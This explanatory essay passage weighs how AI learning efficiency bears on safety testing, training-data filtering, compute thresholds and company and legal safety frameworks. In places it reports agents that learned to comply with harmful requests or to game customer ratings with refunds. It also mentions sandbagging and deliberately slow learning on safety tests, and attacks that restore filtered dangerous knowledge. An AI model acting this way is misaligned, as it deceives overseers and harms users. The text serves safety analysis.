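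Since 2024, François Chollet, a leading critic of language models, has expected AGI within a few decades at most, and he is trying to build it. He told Patel that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years by ending the open sharing of research and drawing everyone into language models. Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), a March podcast episode, introduces him as someone trying to build intelligence from first principles instead of scaling up what already works.

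His claims about catastrophe are much narrower than the conclusions people draw from them. He has argued that AI won't improve itself explosively and that exceptional intelligence alone wouldn't let a machine take over the world, any more than it lets exceptional people do so. Neither claim covers criminals who use AI or institutions that hand over too many decisions to it. He always accepted that civilization might one day build superhuman AI, so his shorter timeline doesn't show that he has grown more worried.

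### When the scores rise

Some people based their scepticism on low ARC scores, which have since risen sharply. In spring 2026, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Semafor suggested that a rapid rise could be a "canary in the coalmine" for AGI. Scores had risen rapidly by September, with Astra.

An early version of this problem came up in 2024. The best entry on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles had scored 34%, and Greenblatt reached 50% on a public set, which may have been easier, by having GPT-4o write many candidate programs for each puzzle. The forum commentator thought that the intelligence had come mostly from Greenblatt, who had turned the pictures into text and written detailed examples of how to reason. Greenblatt replied that both deserved some credit. He said that an untaught child would also be bad at programming, and that a much weaker model would have scored almost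 nothing with the same help.

The commentator had a reasonable policy, which was to change their mind if someone solved ARC within the rules, but to decide how far only after seeing how they had done it. It is harder to defend treating low scores as strong evidence and then dismissing high ones. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a model can really handle novelty, and that a model with this ability would get a high score 80% of the time. Your belief after seeing the score then depends on how often a model without the ability would also score highly:

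| Models without the ability score highly | Belief after a low score | Belief after a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 18% | 89% |
| 70% of the time | 40% | 53% |

If you think developers can easily get high scores through shortcuts, as in the second row, a high score should hardly change your view of the risk, and a low score shouldn't have reassured you much either. Anyone who was greatly reassured by the low scores of early 2026 should have been almost as alarmed by September's high scores.

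ARC Prize handled the change better than many of the people who cite it. It said at launch that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove a system was AGI, and it openly reported that people had lost the lead it had expected them to keep. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

The higher scores weaken the argument from novelty most, because they show that a model with vast stored skill can also work out an unfamiliar situation, at least a small one. They matter less to LeCun's complaint, which is about understanding the physical world, and they barely affect Chollet's bottlenecks, since a model that masters a new game in half as many moves as a person still has to wait for its experiments to finish.

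## When does learning efficiency matter for safety after all?

A data-hungry system could do great harm, at least to targets with weak defences, but an efficient learner might do more harm or be harder to guard against. Several current safeguards depend on models learning slowly or expensively, and would weaken if a model could learn as efficiently as a person. Developers test a model before release and expect the results to stay roughly true. They keep some dangerous texts out of its training data. Governments can keep track of the few companies that can afford to train a leading model. Experiments support some of these claims about efficient learners, but much of the case is still only argument.

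### Tests that go out of date

A test before release measures what a model can do at the time. Suppose testers give a model 40 hours to break into a simulated power company and it fails. If it learns almost nothing from its failures, it will probably keep failing for a criminal who runs it for 400 hours, but if it learns from each one, it might get in after 100 hours, and the testers' report would be wrong. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes this point about future systems in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects them to learn continuously, so one might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later.

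Data-hungry systems improve after release when developers decide to retrain them, which gives regulators an obvious moment to require new tests. An efficient learner could instead improve during ordinary use, and thousands of copies might each learn something different.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, list other ways a model can gain abilities after it is tested. Users can let it reason for longer or give it better tools or secret data. Google's Big Sleep, for example, found a previously unknown software flaw by connecting a language model to a code browser and a debugger. None of this requires efficient learning, so tests before release would have limits even for models that learn inefficiently. Goemans and colleagues treat continual learning as a future problem because today's models stay largely fixed.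 Updating a model's weights on new tasks often makes it worse at old ones.

Agents can already keep notes on their work, though, and the notes can change how they behave. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and write down strategies that had helped. They then asked it for harmful code, keeping the model's weights the same throughout.

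| | Without notes | With notes | With notes and an instruction to treat them only as references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Carried out the harmful request | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

In a second experiment, a simulated customer-service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. Its safety score collapsed at round 60. You could call this efficient learning, since the agent seems to have needed only one customer to learn the wrong lesson.

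These are good demonstrations that a safety test can go out of date, although they used 2025 models in simulated jobs. They measured a loss of caution rather than a gain in ability, since the coding agent could presumably have written the harmful code from the start. A model might also pass a safety test because it lacks a dangerous ability, then acquire that ability in use. This is still an argument rather than a demonstrated result, but it is plausible now that GPT-6 Astra can work out unfamiliar games.

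A model that learns from fewer examples would also be easier to corrupt, because an attacker would have to plant fewer of them. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) warns that someone could steer a model towards false or harmful beliefs by planting data for it to learn from.

Some organizations may avoid the problem by not letting their models learn in use. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model accumulates test reports, security reviews and outside approvals that all refer to one exact set of weights. Changing the weights means losing the approvals. This gives a bank or a hospital a reason to keep its model fixed, but the reason doesn't apply to criminals, who have no approvals to lose.

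Testers could also measure how quickly a model improves, which would make a version of Chollet's measure a safety test. Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. For an efficient learner, the answer would depend on its learning curve. A model that goes from 0% to 5% at hacking during a week of practice may be more worrying than one that stays at 5% all week.

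### Keeping a model ignorant

Developers can also try to make a model safer by never teaching it dangerous facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological weapons from the text.

Their filter looked for documents containing at least two terms from a list they drew up from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strict version removed every match, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training set and 9.36% in a smaller final set. The milder version used a second program to review the matches in the final set, and removed 4.96% of that set. Reviewing documents this way took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

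O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of these questions right, compared with 25% by chance. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on the second test. Filtering didn't reduce their general knowledge.

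In a harder test, O'Brien and colleagues examined whether an attacker could put the knowledge back. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, which usually defeats safeguards that developers add after training. The researchers compared filtering with one of these safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
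|---|---|---|
| Further training on unrelated text | Holds | Soon fails |
| Further training on 305 million tokens about the dangerous subject | Largely holds | Fails much sooner |
| Putting a passage with the answer in the prompt | Fails | Largely holds |
| Both further training on the subject and the passage | Fails | Fails |

The second row is the best evidence for filtering, but it also shows how much filtering depends on inefficient learning. The models had still not caught up after training on 305 million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about five years of eight-hour days to read that much, and would know the subject long before the end. A model that learned as efficiently as a student might recover the missing knowledge from a shelf of textbooks.

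O'Brien and colleagues concede that their attack wasn't large in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be a shortage of good data, since the material and tests they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce. An efficient learner would need less data, so this obstacle would be smaller too.

For the third row, O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, designed so that a non-expert could answer them only with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, so filtering does little to stop a model that can search the web. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, also notes this limit. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read the passage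 without the model's help. That is a fair answer for one abstract, but a weaker one for a system that could read 1,000 papers overnight and learn the field from them, which the experiment didn't test.

A second experiment is more reassuring. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases, as well as whole documents, from the training data. With the finer method, their largest filtered model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. The filter became more effective as the models grew, even though larger models usually learn from fewer examples and so might be expected to get around it more easily.

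But Rathi and Radford's largest model had only 1.8 billion weights, and they warn that a model that learns from few examples might pick up a subject from the text a filter misses. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Some text will always get through the filter, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes accurate labelling at scale as a critical challenge for the method.

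A capable system might also work out the missing knowledge for itself. Neither experiment tested this, since both used small models and mostly measured what those models already knew. Some knowledge would be easier to work out than the rest. A capable system might reinvent a standard laboratory technique, but it could not deduce which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, so it would have to find the results or repeat the experiment.

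### How many people could build one

Training a leading language model takes enormous amounts of text and computing power, so only a few companies can do it. A system that learned efficiently would need less data by definition. If it also needed less computing power, many more people could build one.

Byrnes describes an extreme version of this possibility. He guesses that developers could train a system with human-level ability from scratch, and run it, on roughly one consumer gaming chip. He puts the computing power needed at a thousandth of what companies were using to train language models in 2022. If so, tens of thousands of groups around the world could build such a system once the method was known, and monitoring large data centres would be only slightly useful.

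The number of builders matters because a safety rule has to hold for all of them. If each has an independent 1% chance of releasing something dangerous, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten builders and 95% with 300.

Byrnes bases his guess on opinions about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the essay. The brain is good evidence that efficient learning is possible, but weaker evidence that engineers can reproduce it cheaply. A system can also need little data but a lot of computing power. Astra, for instance, learned ARC Prize's games in fewer moves than most people but at a far higher cost. An efficient learner could be so expensive that only a few companies could afford one.

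He also thinks the change would be sudden. The title of his essay refers to an old scenario in which an AI improves enormously within days or months ("foom") and then wipes out humanity ("doom"). He estimates that once a brain-like method had produced anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 more person-years of research and at most two years. *AI 2027* estimates that the same gap would take millions of person-years.

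Part of his reasoning is that people all share roughly one brain design, which was enough for farming, science and rockets. The design has to be fairly simple because its instructions fit in the human genome. If intelligence has a simple core, somebody could find it all at once.

The other part is a contrast with language models, which became useful quickly by imitating human writing but, he thinks, will struggle to go far beyond it. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games. Getting it to the level of a skilled person would be hard, but getting it further would take little extra work, so it might look unimpressive until shortly before it overtook us. His argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself, although he expects that it would.

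There is little evidence for such a sharp jump. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in potentially lucrative technologies, because somebody usually finds the easy improvements early, but he says they do happen occasionally. His example is the suitcase, which went without wheels for a long time. But a new learning method would probably work badly before it worked well. If its early versions could do even one profitable thing better than language models, investors would notice, and everyone else would get some warning. Byrnes answers that something specific would have to hold the method back for years after its first success, and he can't think what that would be. This disagreement is central, and nobody can settle it by studying language models, which he regards as the wrong kind of system.

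His argument is also awkward for campaigns against large language models, because it implies that the researchers looking for a replacement are the ones whose success would be most dangerous. He says these researchers often describe their work as "robustness" or "adaptability", which makes it sound like safety research.

### When people fight back

Learning efficiency should matter most when a system faces opponents who change their behaviour in response to it, because developers cannot collect training data on defences that nobody has invented yet.

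Suppose a security team changes its defences every week, and an AI attacker can test one idea every ten minutes. If the attacker needs 100 attempts to understand the new defences, it will finish in about 17 hours and have the rest of the week to exploit what it has learned. If it needs 10,000 attempts, it will take 69 days, and the defences will have changed nine times. Running 100 copies at once would solve the attacker's problem only if the copies could practise somewhere else, because on the real network they would set off 100 times as many alarms.

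OpenAI Five is evidence for half of this argument, because its stored skill stopped being enough once ordinary players adapted to it. But it doesn't show that an efficient learner would win a real conflict. The closest evidence for that is Astra's experiments on the defences in AISI's Zero Energy simulation, but the simulation had no security team to respond.

Byrnes imagines a superintelligence that has never heard of cryptocurrency. He expects it could spend a day reading about the subject and playing with the code, then understand it better than any expert. If so, its opponents would gain little from knowing what it couldn't do the day before.

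Defenders could use efficient learners too, but whether that would be enough depends partly on who gets one first and how far ahead they are. Byrnes doubts that weaker AIs could protect us by taking the available money, chips and influence before a stronger one arrived, because he thinks the stronger one could outbid or crush them. This depends on his claim about a sudden jump. If learning ability improved gradually and many organizations had access to it, attackers and defenders would probably improve together.

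### Why an efficient learner might be safer

People learn most social rules from a few examples. Someone told not to read a colleague's letters will usually understand that this covers email too. A model that learns inefficiently may need separate training for letters, email and voicemail, and could still misbehave with a new kind of message. If an efficient learner generalized as people do, its developers could correct it with a few examples, and the correction would cover cases they hadn't thought of.

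This is only an argument, and a system can understand a rule without following it. The customer-service agent quickly learned what earned high ratings, which made it worse at its job. A system that was very good at learning what people want could use that knowledge to help or manipulate them. Byrnes expects brain-like systems to be much more prone to scheming and deception than language models.

Efficient learners might also cope better when conditions change. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that a fixed system isn't safer than one that keeps learning, because its performance gets worse as the world changes, until it becomes unsafe or a person has to step in. A system that could still learn might also adapt to a new safety law without a complete retraining. The concern about fixed systems is reasonable, since a developer can list a system's past failures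 without knowing how it will fail in new conditions.

Current methods don't reliably deliver the benefit, though. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tests driving software that its developers keep updating with new recordings from real roads. One test compares the path the software would choose with the path recorded on the road. By that measure, the final version of one program was better than the original in half of the main runs. But in a simulation, where the software's choices affected what happened next, the final version did worse than the original on every score. A developer who used only the first test could easily have released the worse version.

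## Which conception do safety frameworks and laws use?

Leading developers have published policies that set out when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection, and governments have started to write laws for the same purpose. Almost all of these policies and laws use a narrow form of the performance conception. They are based on whether a model can do particular harmful things, such as helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. They don't consider whether the model is AGI, and they give almost no weight to how much practice it needed.

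### Five triggers

The main company policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The table compares them with the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025.

| Text | What it measures | Does the trigger mention AGI? | Does learning ability count? |
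|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI research, such as "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" | No, only the company's mission does | No |
| Anthropic | Help with chemical or biological weapons, opportunity for sabotage, or the ability to "fully substitute" for its researchers | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | "The minimal set of capabilities" a model needs to cause severe harm | No | No |
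| EU AI Act | "High-impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | No | Yes, as one factor among several |
| California | The risk of killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or of $1 billion in damage, in one incident | No | No |

OpenAI rates models separately in each field and uses two levels. A model is High if it adds significantly to an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no real precedent. So a model can be Critical at hacking, as Astra is, without being Critical at anything else. These rules date from April 2025, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way.

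The thresholds for AI research come closest to a definition of AGI. OpenAI's Critical level is a superhuman AI research scientist, or AI progress sustained at five times the 2024 pace for several months. At that pace, an advance like that from its o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks instead of 20. Anthropic's threshold is lower. It requires either AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for at most five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to using nine times as much computing power, a year at double the pace would be equivalent to using 81 times as much.

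The first half of Anthropic's test is much like the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but it covers only one profession at one company and adds a price limit. A model could pass by using stored skill or by learning on the job, and Anthropic wouldn't have to find out which.

A precise threshold can still be hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

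### How the two laws work

Under the EU's AI Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. This compares models with each other instead of with people, so the standard rises as they improve. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, based on factors that include its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks" and the quality or size of its training data. Chollet's formula gives a learner a lower score if it needed more data, but under the Act a huge training set counts towards a finding of systemic risk.

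California's law covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The largest of them must explain how they assess catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the harm would come from a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

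Companies often set their own threshold for harm much higher. OpenAI's framework covers harms that cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as threats to humanity's existence, and addresses California's definition in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May explaining how its practices fit the California and EU rules.

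Both laws treat the number of operations used in training as a rough guide to ability. This works well for systems that learn from huge amounts of data, because training them takes an enormous amount of computing power. It would work badly for the brain-like learner that Steven Byrnes expects, which would need much less. A system trained on one gaming chip that does 100 trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the EU's threshold. The Commission could still designate such a system, but only if someone noticed it.

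Legislators have rarely tried to define AGI or superintelligence. One attempt is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most domains, including learning and adapting, and might change itself in ways that escape human control. This definition combines the two conceptions because it counts learning among the abilities in which the system must at least match people. But the bill selects systems for government testing by the number of operations used to train them, not by this definition.

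### Why they name particular abilities

Google DeepMind's staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then ask which abilities each would require. They can list abilities in areas such as hacking because people know roughly what a cyberattack involves. No one could apply this method to "AGI causes a disaster" without first specifying the disaster.

OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the ability, and a realistic threat severe enough to count. The danger must go beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

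Specific thresholds also help a company choose safeguards. If a model can help make a virus, its developer can block questions about viruses and watch for suspicious users. If a model could sabotage the company, the developer can limit its access and check its code. A developer who knew only that a model was AGI wouldn't know which of these measures to take. Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments, in which crossing a given threshold requires specific protections.

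Other companies also take this approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers and lists thresholds for specific abilities among the elements they share. Only one of the 12 policies, from the start-up Magic, has "AGI" in its title.

Lists like these are weaker against slow harms. If a water company gradually loses the ability to plan its own repairs by relying on AI, California's definition would not cover the loss, because there is no single incident. OpenAI could count the loss as impossible to remedy, but would struggle to find a test for the AI capability that caused it, since almost any competent model could lead to it.

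Anthropic's threshold for sabotage is an exception because it depends partly on how people use the model. To meet it, a model must have some capacity for autonomy and deception, and the company must also rely on it heavily and give it wide access to sensitive systems. A weaker model could therefore meet the threshold while a stronger one with less access does not.

### What a learning threshold would look like

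Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards once a model can break into 30% of a set of test networks. One model initially breaks into 10% but gains two percentage points with every ten hours of practice. At that rate, it would reach 30% after 100 hours, or about four days of continuous practice. A second model starts at 25% and doesn't improve. On an ordinary test, the second model would seem closer to the threshold, but only the first would reach it.

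A threshold could account for this by specifying an amount of practice as well as a score. Testers would let the model practise for, say, 100 hours on networks built after its training, save its notes, and then test it on different networks. If its score passed 30% at any point, the safeguards would apply.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it can test more often if progress is fast. But these rules mainly concern progress from one version of a model to the next. A developer could also use the margin between the alert threshold and the critical level to allow for what a single version learns in use, with a wider margin for models that learn quickly.

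The test would be harder to trust than an ordinary one. OpenAI lists sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a safety test, among its concerns. A model could also learn slowly on purpose, so testers would have to consider how fast it could plausibly learn as well as how fast it learned in the test.

A threshold for learning efficiency in general, with no dangerous task attached, would work much worse. Bayesian Program Learning might cross it by learning handwriting, though it is no threat. The threshold could also miss a dangerous model. When AISI announced that Claude Mythos Preview had taken over AISI's simulated company network, no model had a verified score above 2% on ARC-AGI-3, so a regulator waiting for high scores on unfamiliar games would not have acted.

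### Could anyone recognize AGI in time?

The computer scientists who distinguish capability from power also object more broadly to treating AGI as a threshold. They contrast it with the atom bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because everybody could see when it worked and its effects were immediate. They expect no level of ability at which a general system obviously becomes a different kind of thing, and they expect its economic effects to depend on how quickly firms reorganize around it, which took decades with electricity.

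They conclude that people can recognize AGI only in retrospect. AGI matters because of its supposed effects on the world, but a definition has to describe the system, and nobody can tell from the system at release what those effects will be. On this view, if a company announced that it had built AGI, no business or government should do anything differently the next day.

The economic part of the argument fits the slow adoption of AI by US firms. The argument is much weaker for misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt the technology.

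The argument is a better case for specific thresholds than for no thresholds. Safeguards have to be in place before the harm occurs, so a company needs a warning it can detect in advance. OpenAI's Critical rating for hacking provided one, and the company restricted access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities without having to settle whether the model was AGI. By contrast, the best-known attempt to make AGI itself a trigger was in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and the two companies removed that trigger.

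### Judging the definitions themselves

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* starts from the same confusion but proposes a procedure for comparing definitions instead of abandoning the term. Its framework, called DAF-AGI, rates each definition on five questions:

| Definition | Could judges agree on a test? | Does it require breadth? | Is it explicit about autonomy? | Is it clear what the system must match? | Does it keep its meaning over time? |
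|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Better than people at many tasks" | Partly | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Levels of AGI | Partly | High | High | Partly | Partly |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | High | High | Partly | High | Partly |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partly | High | Partly |

Chollet's definition is weaker on the last question because its tests change. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 aren't directly comparable, even though ARC Prize was open about the change. Levels of AGI does better than the charter on autonomy because it specifies the role autonomy plays.

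The paper's only author chose the definitions and assigned the ratings, and says that others still need to test whether they would reach the same ratings. The paper presents the framework as a way to settle public claims that AGI has arrived. If you wanted a definition that triggers safeguards early, you would accept more false alarms. If you wanted one for forecasting, you would care most about whether it followed a measurable trend.

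The second part of the framework is an unscored audit. It covers who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system qualifies, whether any outsider can check or appeal, and who can change the rule. A definition isn't false just because its author has an interest in it, but a country that copies a company's definition into its law may in effect let the company decide when the law applies. The paper argues that countries need to be able to challenge and revise the definitions they import, and that giving this job to an unaccountable ministry at home wouldn't solve the problem.

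The audit is at least as useful for safety thresholds as for AGI. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group advises on whether a model's safeguards are adequate, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another company official decide, though the policy requires outside review in some cases. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, complains that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

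A company may gain publicity by announcing AGI, but announcing that its model has crossed a danger threshold brings delays and extra costs. So we should worry that companies will declare AGI too early and danger too late. OpenAI did declare Astra Critical, which counts in its favour, but one case doesn't show what a company would do if it were losing to a rival. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's case for safety is good enough.

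### What a vague word can still do

The term AGI is still useful, because lists of dangerous abilities cover only the dangers someone has thought of. Anthropic notes that when it wrote its first policy, in September 2023, language models did little except chat. They can now browse the web, run code and operate computers, and each new ability brought new risks. A company that plans several years ahead needs some way to talk about systems that can do most things, including things nobody has listed. Google DeepMind used a level of general ability for this purpose in its long-term safety plan, while keeping specific thresholds in its framework.

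Forecasters also benefit from a shared target. If researchers repeat a survey question every few years, a change in the answers is informative even when the target is somewhat arbitrary. But a forecast for "AGI" is hard to use without a definition, because the date depends heavily on the definition, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers showed.

"Recession" works in a similar way. Economists argue about its definition, and in the United States a committee dates recessions after the fact. In December 2008 it announced that one had begun a year earlier. The word still helps people forecast recessions and plan for them. But extended unemployment benefits start when a state's unemployment figures cross a set level, whether or not the committee has declared a recession.
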